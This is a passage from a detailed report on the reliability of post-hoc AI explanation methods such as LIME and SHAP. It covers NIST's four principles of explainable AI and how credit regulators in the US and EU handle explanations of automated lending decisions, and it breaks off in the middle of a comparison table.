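
The independent rule avoids this problem but runs the model on applicants who could not exist. Kumar and colleagues called the choice between the rules a catch-22. Developers can also build biased models whose explanations hide the bias.

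Another of their examples has a single feature. The score is 2 − (x − 1)², x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the population, and the average score is 0. Someone with x = 1 scores 2, so SHAP gives x an attribution of +2. A score of 2 is the maximum, so any change in x would lower it, but this person might conclude from the positive attribution that a higher x would raise it. The attribution correctly measures how far the score is above average, but it doesn't help this person decide whether to change x.

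Kumar and colleagues also cited two studies, run by other researchers, on how people use SHAP. In one, many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP's output meant and still relied on it to decide whether a model was ready for use. The other found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a prediction was correct. Both studies concern particular tools and tasks. Kumar and colleagues' mathematical examples are harder to dismiss because they hold even when Shapley values are computed exactly.

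### When methods disagree (2022)

By 2022 an analyst could easily run several explanation methods on the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies who used such methods. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one counted for or against the prediction. They did not mind if the numbers differed, since LIME and SHAP use different scales.

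The researchers turned these concerns into six measures, four of which compare the top features of two explanations. For example, LIME's top three features for a refused loan might be postcode (against), income (against) and age (for), while SHAP's might be postcode (against), a missed payment (against) and income (for).

| Measure | What counts as a match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | The feature is in both lists | 2/3 |
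| Rank agreement | It is also in the same place | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | It is in both lists with the same sign | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | It has the same place and the same sign | 1/3 |

The other two measures compare how the methods order a chosen set of features. Krishna and colleagues applied all six measures to six explanation methods. On COMPAS data with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in partly opposite orders. Feature agreement was higher, but it compared only the top five of the seven features, and any two such lists share at least three. On news articles, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. On photographs, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same large patches, while two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

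Random sampling does not explain these results. The researchers increased the number of samples until the explanations stabilized, and they computed the Shapley values exactly for the COMPAS data.

They then showed 25 people, about half of them academics, pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction. When a disagreement involved SHAP, participants chose SHAP 66.7% of the time. Many of the reasons they gave, such as a method's theory or how recent it was, had nothing to do with the case. About a third of the reasons were that one explanation fitted their intuition better, which is a judgement of plausibility, like the one the loan officer made when he read the bank's letter.

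Of the 14 practitioners who had met disagreements in their own work, 12 resolved them by arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve them. This is the source of the study's best-known figure, 86%. The other two suggested measuring faithfulness. The sample is too small for the percentage to mean much, though it would be surprising if most banks had a better procedure.

*Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) compared LIME, SHAP and a gradient method and concluded that relying on them might be worse than not using them. Disagreement between the methods is not enough to establish that conclusion. If two methods answer the same question differently, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which.

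### A proof about SHAP (2022–2023)

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that SHAP may be no better than guessing for some questions about how a model's output would change if one feature of a given case changed slightly, such as whether an applicant's score would rise if she earned more.

The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if it has local accuracy, meaning that its attributions add up to the difference between the output being explained and the average output. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. The theorem applies to SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which have both properties, but not to LIME, which doesn't have both.

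An analyst uses the attributions to decide between two possibilities, for example that the score rises with income near this applicant or that it falls. Specificity is the probability of correctly accepting the first possibility, sensitivity is the probability of correctly detecting the second, and both refer to the worst case among all the models under consideration. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

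Someone who ignores the model and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, which reaches this limit, so no rule for reading the attributions can do better.

The proof assumes that the feature can take a continuous range of values around the case, and that the comparison data include values outside the neighbourhood the analyst cares about. It also assumes that the family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with straight-line pieces outside it, which is true of ordinary neural networks.

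A model with only one feature, income, shows why the theorem holds. Suppose an applicant's score is 571 and the average is 600. By completeness, the attribution of income must be −29. Another €1,000 of income could raise her score by 5 points in one model and lower it by 5 points in another, with the second model's scores for people with very different incomes set so that the average is still 600. Both models give −29, so she cannot tell from the attribution whether a higher income would raise or lower her score. The output of models made of decision trees changes in steps, so they do not strictly meet the second assumption, but this example works for them too.

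A worst case over all possible models may never occur in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image, and tested whether attributions could reveal the direction of a feature's effect and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but not on images. The tabular networks were small, and the study did not include the boosted trees that banks use most.

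They recommended answering the question directly by changing the feature and running the model again. They also calculated how many runs are enough for a model whose output cannot change too steeply. About 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a 5% change in any of ten features, alone or together, moves the output by more than 1%. This test detects such an effect at least 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm. With one feature, their formula requires only five runs. The bank's analyst used this more reliable method by rerunning the refused application with a higher income.

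*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proved that exact Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. It defines relevance logically, counting a feature as relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of facts that guarantees the prediction. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proved that simple attributions fail even on simple models, where a single group of correlated features is enough to cause the failure. It proposed scoring groups of features together, which would also remove the problem of duplicates.

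### How defenders reply

Defenders say that different methods answer different questions, so they need not agree. Kumar and colleagues' one-feature example supports this. At x = 1, LIME with a narrow neighbourhood would report a slope of about zero, while SHAP reports +2. Both are right, because a small change in x would barely change the score, and the score is 2 points above average. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) answers Rudin along these lines. It treats local explanations as tools of their own, which can show details that a global explanation misses, and it calls for validating them systematically, whereas Rudin would abandon them. This is a good defence of the methods, but it helps users only if they know which question their method answers, and the participants who chose SHAP because it was newer did not choose it on that basis.

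Another reply is that an approximate explanation can still reveal faults, as LIME did with the classifier that identified wolves by the snow behind them. The critics' results do not refute this, but a supervisor should worry about false reassurance. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that a model may still use a feature whose attribution is zero, so a fault can go uninvestigated because the explanation did not show it.

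*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) reports that pessimism about these methods now prevails in medicine and beyond. It notes that some critics think any match between an explanation and the model's reasoning is due to chance. That claim is too strong, given how well LIME did on its inventors' small models.

The third reply concerns instability, part of which comes from LIME's random samples. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) looked into the sources of this uncertainty, and *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020) modelled it for LIME and SHAP, so that an analyst can see how uncertain each attribution is. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proved that a variant of LIME has a maximum instability of

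L = G / (2σ)

where G is the model's steepest gradient and σ is the spread of the altered copies. Doubling the spread halves the limit. But this stability comes from a wider neighbourhood, so it can cost faithfulness. More samples do reduce the noise, and a bank has no excuse for sending out explanations that change when it reruns the software. They do nothing about the disagreements that Krishna and colleagues found after the explanations had settled.

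*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains the model so that different explanation methods agree about it. A model trained this way may well be easier to explain, but the methods can agree on a wrong explanation.

### Whether the problems have shrunk (2025–2026)

In August 2025, a month before SC 42 published TS 6254, *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) strengthened the critics' case with a new proof. An applicant who receives an explanation can narrow the set of models that would give her that score to those that would also give her that explanation. The paper calls the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex than the original one, where complexity measures how well the models in a set can fit random noise.

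By this definition, SHAP is not informative about decision trees in general, and gradients are not informative about smooth functions in general. A deep tree can match one applicant's explanation and still make almost any prediction for other applicants. SHAP becomes informative if the recipient knows that the tree is shallow, and gradients do if the recipient knows that the model changes gently. A developer could make the explanation informative by disclosing such facts, or by guaranteeing that it holds for a region around the applicant. The definition is demanding, since an explanation can rule out many models and still fail if the remaining set is no less complex. Still, the proof covers trees directly, which Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem did not.

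Recent experiments have had mixed results. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested SHAP and LIME on groups of models with about equal accuracy. On Californian house prices, 6% of the faithfulness checks failed for each method. On wine quality, 26% failed for SHAP and 20% for LIME. Random attributions have a rank correlation of about zero, whereas SHAP scored 0.63 on houses and 0.29 on wine, and LIME scored 0.71 and 0.31. The explanations therefore contain information about the model, but how much depends on the data.

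*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) found that LIME was the most stable of three methods but scored low on faithfulness. The 2021 result on readable models was the opposite. The two studies used different models, settings and measures, so a firm that wanted to justify either method could find a benchmark that favoured it.

The measures of faithfulness remain doubtful. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) removed between 3 and 82 features from the inputs of several models. For XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, the faithfulness score stayed at about 0.62 for both SHAP and LIME, however many features were removed. Both methods may have found the three features that mattered, or the score may hardly respond to the explanation, and an auditor who saw only the score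 could not tell which. For images, *Feature salience* (2026) found that attributions largely follow structural properties of the picture that are unrelated to what the model learned, a result similar to the 2018 edge detector finding.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) also gives a counterexample to Rudin's claim about accuracy. The most accurate black box ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.0% for a readable model. A new predictor built from the black box's explanations performed almost as well as the black box. This suggests that a firm can keep the extra accuracy without losing much explanation. But the test compares outputs, and Rudin argued in the case of COMPAS that a model can reproduce another's outputs for different reasons. The study also reports an easy mistake to make with LIME. Reading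 the most obvious entry in its output reversed every explanation, and the researchers noticed this only during development.

Researchers now also apply the older explanation methods to language models. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to 116 internal features, which are patterns in a language model's activations that are taken to represent concepts. The researchers changed each feature and measured the effect on the output. SHAP's importance ranking had a correlation of 0.26 with the measured effects. For the direction of the effect, SHAP's correlation was −0.05, no better than chance, while the weights of a simple linear classifier had a correlation of 0.41.

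*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) instead follows Rudin in building models to be explainable from the start. It calls an attribution faithful if the attribution predicts, within a set tolerance, the effect of changing the model's inputs or internal states, and if training has prepared the model for those changes. The second condition addresses the strange cases that deletion creates. Someone still has to choose which changes to test and what tolerance to allow.

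Shanklin, Němeček and Biega argued in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (November 2026) that such choices are unavoidable. They proved that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third measure can each rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The idea of faithfulness, they said, does not settle which comparisons to make, what result counts in an explanation's favour or how to combine the results, so anyone who uses a measure should justify it by the purpose of the explanation. When they applied this to a US bank's proposed procedure for choosing the reasons in its refusal letters, the purpose of the letters justified some of the bank's choices and left others open.

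## NIST's four principles and what NIST did next (2020–2025)

Several of the critical studies were already out when NIST began to define a good explanation. In February 2019, a presidential order directed NIST to draw up a plan on AI (Tiedrich, Choi and Yoon, *NIST Solicits Comments on Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). NIST's August 2019 plan included explainability among the properties of trustworthy AI. A year later, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Draft)* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) proposed four principles for explainable systems. One of them, "explanation accuracy", was that a system's explanations should be faithful.

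NISTIR 8312 is a non-binding research report. NIST released the draft on 18 August 2020, according to Hunton Privacy Blog's *NIST Publishes Proposed Principles for Explainable AI Systems* (2020), and took comments until mid-October. NIST's *Comments Received on Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* lists more than 50 submissions from technology companies, academics, civil society groups and firms with a direct interest in credit decisions, such as Bank of America, the credit bureau TransUnion and the online lender Upstart. NIST then held a three-day online workshop in January 2021, which Phillips, Hahn and colleagues summarised in *NIST Explainable AI Workshop Summary* (2022). NIST published the final version of the report, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues), in 2021.

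### The four principles and one refused loan

The applicant who scored 571 points, and whose bank told her that her income was too low, makes a good test of the principles.

A system meets the first principle, Explanation, by supplying evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. The bank meets it because its letter gives a reason. Phillips and colleagues deliberately attached no measure of quality to this principle, so a letter that gave an irrelevant reason would also meet it.

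The second principle, Meaningful, requires that the intended recipient understand the explanation. The applicant understands the sentence about her income. She would probably not understand a list of 80 attributions with plus and minus signs, but the bank's analyst would, so the same explanation can meet the principle for one reader and fail it for another. NIST's news release on the draft used the example of a loan, where a software designer might want an explanation to improve the system, while an applicant might want to know why the bank turned her down.

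The letter fails the third principle, Explanation Accuracy, because the applicant's postcode affected her score far more than her income did. Phillips and colleagues distinguish this from decision accuracy, which is whether the system's judgement was right. If the applicant really is a poor risk, the bank made a sound decision but gave a false account of it.

The fourth principle, Knowledge Limits, concerns whether the model should have scored her at all. Suppose the bank built the model from data on people with permanent jobs, and she works on six-month contracts. The system should detect that her case is outside its design and pass it to a loan officer. It should do the same if her case is within its design but its confidence is too low. Phillips and colleagues illustrate both situations with a program that identifies birds. In the first, a user gives it a picture of an apple, and in the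 second, a picture of a bird that is too blurred to identify.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, commented on the four principles in *FLI Comments to NIST on Explainable AI Principles* (2021). It called Knowledge Limits perhaps the most important of them and argued that a system does not meet it merely by printing a probability next to each answer. Phillips and colleagues found so little research on evaluating knowledge limits that they left the subject out of their chapter on evaluation.

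The applicant can check the first two principles herself, but checking the other two requires access to the model, which the bank controls.

### What changed between draft and final

ComplexDiscovery's *Content Assessment* (2020) reprints the opening of the draft, including its definitions of the principles. The final report changed all four.

| Principle | Draft (August 2020) | Final (September 2021) |
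|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Evidence or reasons "for all outputs" | Evidence or reasons "for outputs and/or processes" |
| Meaningful | Understandable to "individual users" | Understandable to "the intended consumer(s)" |
| Explanation Accuracy | Correctly reflects the process that generated the output | Correctly reflects the reason for the output, or the system's process, or both |
| Knowledge Limits | Operates only under its design conditions *or* with sufficient confidence | Operates only under its design conditions *and* with sufficient confidence |

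NIST published the comments without replies, so any link between a comment and a change is an inference from the wording. That inference is fairly safe for the largest change. Google (2020) quoted the phrase "for all outputs" and objected to the apparent assumption that every AI system has to be explainable. People may not care why an app recommended a film when they can scroll past it. ITI (2020), a trade association of technology companies, made the same objection and asked NIST to drop the word "obligates" from the first principle. In the final report, Phillips and colleagues accept that some AI systems may not need explanations, and they apply the principles only to systems "intended or required to be explainable". They also removed "obligates" from the first principle.

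That limit leaves legislators to decide which systems must be explainable, and developers to decide which ones are meant to be explainable. Credit is a relatively easy case because US and EU law already call for information about credit decisions, as Phillips and colleagues note. But a company in an unregulated field could say that it never intended its system to be explainable, and the four principles would then not apply to that system.

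Google's second objection concerned explanations of single outputs. Using the language model GPT-3 as an example, Google argued that nobody could understand an explanation that correctly reflected the interaction of 175 billion weights, and that producing one for every output would take too much computation. It suggested that a general account of the system might be more useful, such as a model card, a short document on a model's design, uses and limits. The final wording allows this because a system can now supply reasons for its processes instead of its outputs. Phillips and colleagues define "process" to include documentation and information about the data.

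The refused applicant is worse off under the new wording. To meet the first principle in the draft, the bank would have had to give reasons for her score. Under the final text, it could instead give a general description of how its model works.

Other changes made the report stricter or broader. The draft defined an output as the result of a query, and the Future of Life Institute pointed out that an AI agent carries out a series of actions instead of answering one question. Haga and Vickers (2020), of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation, raised a similar problem with self-driving cars. The final definition covers actions and gives automated driving as an example. The change from "or" to "and" in the fourth principle may only correct a slip, but the draft, read literally, would have let a model score people it was never designed for, as long as its confidence was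 high.

NIST did not adopt two suggestions from ITI. ITI wanted NIST to call the four items "attributes", because policymakers tend to treat principles as final. It also asked NIST to state that nobody should yet use them to test or certify products, since they were not quantifiable and certification might create misplaced confidence. By contrast, IRT Saint-Exupery (2020), a French research institute, wanted the report to discuss how explanations could help certify critical systems.

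### LIME, SHAP and the missing warning

Phillips and colleagues introduce LIME and SHAP in section 6.2.1 of the final report, calling each a "commonly-used" method. Both were common enough that a survey of the field needed to include them, but the descriptions omit choices that can change the results. The report explains that LIME queries nearby points, but not that the analyst decides how near. It describes SHAP as comparing each feature's value with "a default value" without discussing where the default comes from.

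There are smaller problems too. Phillips and colleagues give logistic regression as LIME's default simple model, but LIME's inventors fitted a linear model by least squares. Phillips and colleagues also describe SHAP as a method for regression, which means predicting a number. Burt and Hall (2020), writing for bnh.ai, a law firm that specialises in AI, had told NIST in *Comments on NIST XAI Draft Whitepaper* that SHAP also works for classification.

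Rudin, who had argued for readable models in 2018, made a more important request in her comments on the draft. She asked NIST to add a warning about using approximations as explanations, with the COMPAS dispute as the example. She wrote that many people had found LIME's explanations misleading and that LIME was suitable only for low-stakes decisions (Rudin, 2020). Section 6.2.1 of the final report has no such warning. NIST did accept her correction to its summary of her work, almost word for word, so the literature review represents her position accurately. Three pages later, the report presents the methods she criticised without mentioning her criticism.

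Section 6.3, "Adversarial Attacks on Explainability", does record that explanations can mislead. One attack exploits LIME's altered copies of a case, which often look unlike any real case. A dishonest bank could build a system that recognises the copies and scores them with a harmless model, while scoring real applicants with a biased one. LIME would then describe the harmless model. Phillips and colleagues also cite work on "fairwashing", in which a company presents a fairer model as an explanation of an unfair one.

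Most of the failures that researchers had found by then could happen without anyone cheating. For example, the bank that blamed the applicant's income may have run standard software with default settings and believed the result. The heading may still lead a reader to conclude that explanations mislead mainly when someone is cheating.

The experiments that showed ordinary failure do appear in the report, but as part of Section 7.2's survey of ways to measure explanation accuracy. In these experiments, researchers randomised a network's weights or deleted the most important pixels. Phillips and colleagues describe what the researchers measured but mostly leave out what they found, so readers don't learn that popular methods had done badly on these tests. For example, they cite Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test without mentioning that two methods failed it.

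The survey also describes a test that treats an explanation as a small model and counts how often it predicts the same output as the original model. In section 6.3, however, Phillips and colleagues report that an explanation can mimic a model's predictions and still be inaccurate. This finding undermines the test, but they do not connect the two passages.

A bank could take advantage of this. Suppose refused applicants mostly live in poorer districts and have lower incomes, so the rule "refuse anyone who earns less than €36,000" matches the model's decisions for 90 applicants out of 100. The bank's letter about income then does well on the first measure. But if the bank changes each input and records the effect on the score, income accounts for 3 points and postcode for 47, and the letter does badly. Section 7.2 of the report includes both approaches, but the report gives no rule for choosing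 between them.

Phillips and colleagues deliberately left the choice open. They say the principle "allows for flexibility in explanation accuracy metrics" because a short explanation may suit one audience and a detailed one another. Microsoft (2020) had similarly argued in its comments that universal metrics are impractical because situations and audiences vary so much. Phillips and colleagues give the alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" as an example of useful brevity. It does not explain why forecasters expect a tornado, so it might score low on some accuracy metrics, but more detail would slow people down.

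This is a good reason to tolerate missing detail, but not errors. The bank could have said "We refused you because of your postcode", which is incomplete but true, and just as short and easy to understand as its original, wrong sentence. The tornado warning is also incomplete but true. The report treats both missing detail and errors as matters of explanation accuracy, which makes it easier to defend a wrong explanation as a simplified one.

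Burt and Hall had asked for more help. They reported that major lenders worried about spending years and millions of dollars on an explanation method, only to learn that regulators rejected it or that it was inaccurate. They said the draft came "tantalizingly close" to addressing this but offered nothing concrete. They suggested some procedures, such as simulating data in which the true drivers of the outcome are known and checking whether the method finds them. They also listed research that the draft had missed, and section 7.2 of the final report cites one of those papers. NIST thus updated its list of possible measures but recommended none of them.

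Haga and Vickers doubted that anyone could do much better. Even in a carefully controlled experiment with few variables, correlations between variables can lead to different explanations. They asked NIST to spell out what research would make explanation accuracy a usable metric. That is still a good request, because the final report lists many studies without setting an order for the research.

### People explain themselves badly too

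Phillips and colleagues also asked whether people meet the four principles, and concluded that they mostly do not. People meet the first principle because they readily produce explanations. But they often fail the second, as when jurors misunderstand what forensic scientists tell them.

The evidence on the third principle is the most striking. In experiments on "choice blindness", researchers mislead participants about what they chose earlier, and many participants then give reasons for a choice they never made. One such study, at a market, used the taste of jam and the smell of tea. Even when people recognise a face correctly, they are wrong about which features they used. They seem to make many decisions first and find the reasons afterwards. A loan officer's sincere account of why he refused an application may therefore be no more faithful than the bank's letter.

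People do somewhat better on knowledge limits. They are poor at estimating their general ability, but their confidence in a particular answer predicts better than chance whether it is correct.

Phillips and colleagues call these results a benchmark for AI systems and suggest that AI may eventually meet some of society's expectations better than people do. They also see promise in combining AI and people. The Future of Life Institute worried that readers would mistake the benchmark for a pass mark, and asked NIST to call human performance a baseline, not a "threshold of acceptability". The final report uses the word "baseline" in places and acknowledges the dispute over whether machines should meet a higher standard than people, but its conclusion still offers human performance as a benchmark without that qualification.

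NIST kept the section, although Haga and Vickers had recommended cutting all of it. They said that it reviewed only human weaknesses and mixed up novices with experts, and that a fairer comparison would be with teachers and journalists, whose job is to explain complicated things.

Comparing models with people shows that an explanation can be fluent and honest but still false. But the comparison is a poor argument for lowering the standard for models. An analyst can rerun an applicant's case through a model with a different postcode and see what happens to the score, but can't rerun a loan officer's decision with one fact changed. If anything, the standard for models can be stricter because the evidence is easier to get.

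### A measurement agenda or an empty requirement

One can read the report as preparation for measurement. NIST is a measurement institute, and Phillips and colleagues present the principles as a "roadmap for future measurement and evaluation activities". When NIST released the draft, Phillips said, "I don't think we know yet what the right benchmarks are for explainability." On this reading, the report did some necessary early work by separating an explanation's accuracy from how well people understand it, so that nobody measures one in place of the other.

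A less generous reader would see a requirement that no one can fail. Phillips and colleagues write that practical needs will influence how the principles are addressed "(or dismissed)". They also allow that a system may count as more explainable if it can generate more than one type of explanation. Taken alone, this would reward a bank for producing more explanations, whether or not they were correct. A bank that can choose its own measure of accuracy will presumably choose one on which it does well.

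This second reading goes too far, because a gross error can violate the accuracy principle even without an agreed metric. Two reruns of the model were enough to show that the bank's letter failed. But the report gives an honest lender that has taken care over its explanations no way to prove that they are accurate enough, which was Burt and Hall's complaint, and a supervisor can do little about cases between the obviously false and the obviously true.

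The first reading therefore fits a research report better. The danger is that others will treat the principles as if the measuring had already been done. *Can AI Explain Itself?*, a note from the law firm Wiley, already described the draft as a potential framework for organising explainability standards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce broadly supported the principles but reminded NIST that the field was at an early stage. A roadmap also creates an expectation that someone will do the work it sets out, so NIST's later documents are a fair test of how far the measurement work got.

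### The AI Risk Management Framework (2023)

In the 2021 report, Phillips and colleagues wrote that a framework was needed to manage the risks of AI, and that NIST had asked for information about one that July. NIST released the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It is voluntary and is meant for organisations that design, develop, use or evaluate AI.

The framework makes "explainable and interpretable" one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, which also include safety and privacy. NIST's distinction between the two terms follows the work of David Broniatowski, who co-wrote the four principles and argued in a separate 2021 NIST report that explainability and interpretability are different requirements. One of the framework's many desired outcomes is that an organisation explains, validates and documents its model.

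The framework gave explainability a permanent place in NIST's guidance, but it did not settle how to measure explanation accuracy. A bank that follows it has to think about explanation and keep records, but can still send the letter about income. NIST later justified this approach in its 2024 standards plan, which described process-oriented frameworks as especially important while there are no metrics to support performance-based standards. Such frameworks are useful early on because a bank can set up a process before anyone knows how to measure the result, but this also makes it easy to stop at the process.

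### Where the 2024 plan ranks explainability

NIST's standards plan of July 2024 sorts topics into three tiers using four criteria: whether experts widely recognise a need for international standards, whether global involvement would improve them, whether producing them quickly would make them more useful, and whether the scientific groundwork exists. NIST applied these criteria by judgement and did not calculate a score.

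| Tier | Examples |
|---|---|
| Urgently needed and ready for standardisation | Terminology; measurement methods and metrics; transparency between the companies that develop and use AI |
| Needed, but requiring more scientific work | Measuring energy use; checking conformity with other standards; test datasets |
| Needed, but requiring significant foundational work | Techniques for interpretability and explainability; arranging how people and AI work together; measuring the performance of AI hardware |

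Nearly three years after publishing the final version of the four principles, NIST still placed explainability techniques in the last tier because it lacked evidence that they are useful. It did not consider AI measurement immature in general, since it put measurement methods in the first tier, while noting that some of them needed more study.

The ranking also applies to techniques, not to everything called explainability. Terminology is in the first tier, so a committee could reasonably define "explanation" before anyone knows how to test one. Model cards and similar disclosures are also in the first tier because they are well studied. In the refused applicant's case, a standard could already specify what the bank's supplier must disclose about the model, but a standard for the accuracy of her letter would have to wait. This is close to the distinction Google proposed in 2020 between describing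 a system and explaining its individual outputs.

NIST also suggested that people discussing explainability standards consider how far testing and transparency might bring similar benefits, a point that rarely comes up in debates about explanation methods. A supervisor who suspects that a bank's model penalises certain districts can run thousands of applications through it, changing only the postcode, and can read the result without LIME or SHAP. Such testing is less useful to an applicant, who wants to know about one decision and cannot run the model.

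The plan's one-paragraph entry on explainability cites Broniatowski's report and a 2021 article as examples of ongoing research, but it does not cite the four principles. The entry reviews no experiments, so it is better evidence of what NIST's experts thought than of how well any method works. In April 2025 NIST reissued the plan with what it called "minor editorial updates", so the ranking presumably stayed the same. Five months later, SC 42 published TS 6254, its specification on explainability.

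Other committees had not waited either. The plan's appendix lists two IEEE projects on explainable AI: a guide to its architecture and a standard meant to achieve "clarity and interoperability". NIST saw publishing guidelines or technical reports as a legitimate way to move early, since they take less time than a standard, prescribe less, and can later serve as its basis. But few standards bodies track what happens to a document after publication, beyond counting sales or downloads, so a committee might not find out that it had moved too early.

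The appendix also helps explain why committees tend to move early. Computers on a network need a common protocol before they can communicate, but most AI systems work without any standard. NIST observed that AI standards have therefore tended to come late and to deal with technologies that are "already gaining traction". SHAP was already widely used when NIST published the plan.

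## How regulators took up explanation methods (2018–2026)

NIST could leave explanation accuracy unmeasured because nobody had to follow its report. Data protection authorities and financial supervisors had less freedom because they enforced laws that already entitled people to reasons for some decisions. Those laws didn't name a technique, so each regulator had to decide whether to mention LIME and SHAP, and what to ask of firms when there was no agreed way to measure faithfulness.

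### What the law already required

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right to contest decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect them, and to ask for a human to step in. The company must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". But only recital 71, part of the law's non-binding preamble, mentions a right to an explanation of a particular decision, so lawyers disagreed for years over whether the right existed.

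Credit bureaus could also argue that they only calculate a score and that the lender makes the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected this argument in 2023, in a case about the German bureau SCHUFA. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a note by the law firm Arthur Cox, the score itself counts as the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

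Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have entitled refused credit applicants in the US to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) set out the details in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022). The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender may not tick the closest item on a sample form, or say only that the applicant's score was too low. It must disclose a principal reason even if the link to creditworthiness is obscure, as with the age of a car, but it need not explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant.

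The bank that gave income as the reason when the postcode was decisive would break this rule. The rule also suits feature attribution, because a lender can turn a ranked list of features directly into a list of principal reasons.

Even with a readable model, the ranking depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with. The official interpretation of Regulation B offers two methods for scoring systems. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or of those who only just passed. On the scorecard that starts everyone at 500 points and has a cut-off of 600, if half of all applicants get the points for income, half get the points for three years in a job, and a quarter lose points for a missed payment, the only passing score is 610.

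| Factor | This applicant | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above €30,000 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Three years in the same job | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| Recent missed payment | −40 | −10 | 0 |

Compared with the average applicant, she is 30 points short on missed payments and 25 short on time in her job, so missed payments are the first reason. Compared with applicants who just passed, she is 40 points short on missed payments and 50 short on time in her job, so time in her job is the first reason. SHAP with the independent rule would give the first answer, since it also measures from the average applicant. Both answers are true, and Regulation B accepts both, along with any method that gives substantially similar results. A lender with a neural network has no scorecard to read the points from, so it has to estimate them, and the regulation includes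 no test of the estimate.

### An explanation contrary to the facts

An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The bureau told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed that any further details were a trade secret. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was insufficient. Vienna's city council declined to enforce the ruling, and the dispute reached the CJEU.

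The facts in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) resemble those of the bank's letter. The bureau gave the customer information showing that her credit standing was very good, but its profiling had found that she could not afford €10 a month. The Viennese court that referred the case pointed out that the right is useless if people cannot check what a company tells them, because any company can then supply incorrect information. The court's expert said a check would need the customer's data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. He also wanted a list of scores that the bureau had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

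The CJEU ruled that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A complex formula or a description of every step does not satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

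The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement, although the Court did not say how to measure it. Others can also check the form of explanation the Court suggested. An authority with access to the model can test "With a different postcode you would have scored 618" by running the model once, whereas testing "Income contributed −29 points" requires first settling what the number means.

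Such a statement can still mislead by omission. If a very high income would also have raised the applicant's score above 600, the bank could truthfully tell her that and never mention the postcode. A rule against this would have to specify which changes a company must report, and the CJEU did not decide that.

### Which documents name LIME and SHAP

Four documents show how differently public bodies handled the methods. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, wrote guidance with The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. They sent NIST a version dated 20 May 2020 as a comment on the four principles (ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, 2020). The CFPB issued Circular 2022-03 in 2022, and the Swiss financial supervisor, FINMA, issued *Governance and risk management when using artificial intelligence* in 2024. *Managing explanations*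 (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) came from the Financial Stability Institute (FSI), part of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. It reviewed explanation methods and proposed changes to the rules on model risk, the risk of losses from wrong or misused models.

| Document | Names LIME or SHAP? | Limits mentioned | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
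| ICO and The Alan Turing Institute | Both | Unstable; LIME's neighbourhood is hard to define; SHAP is slow and assumes unrelated features | Readable models where possible; otherwise suitable tools, with their limits disclosed | Good practice, under review |
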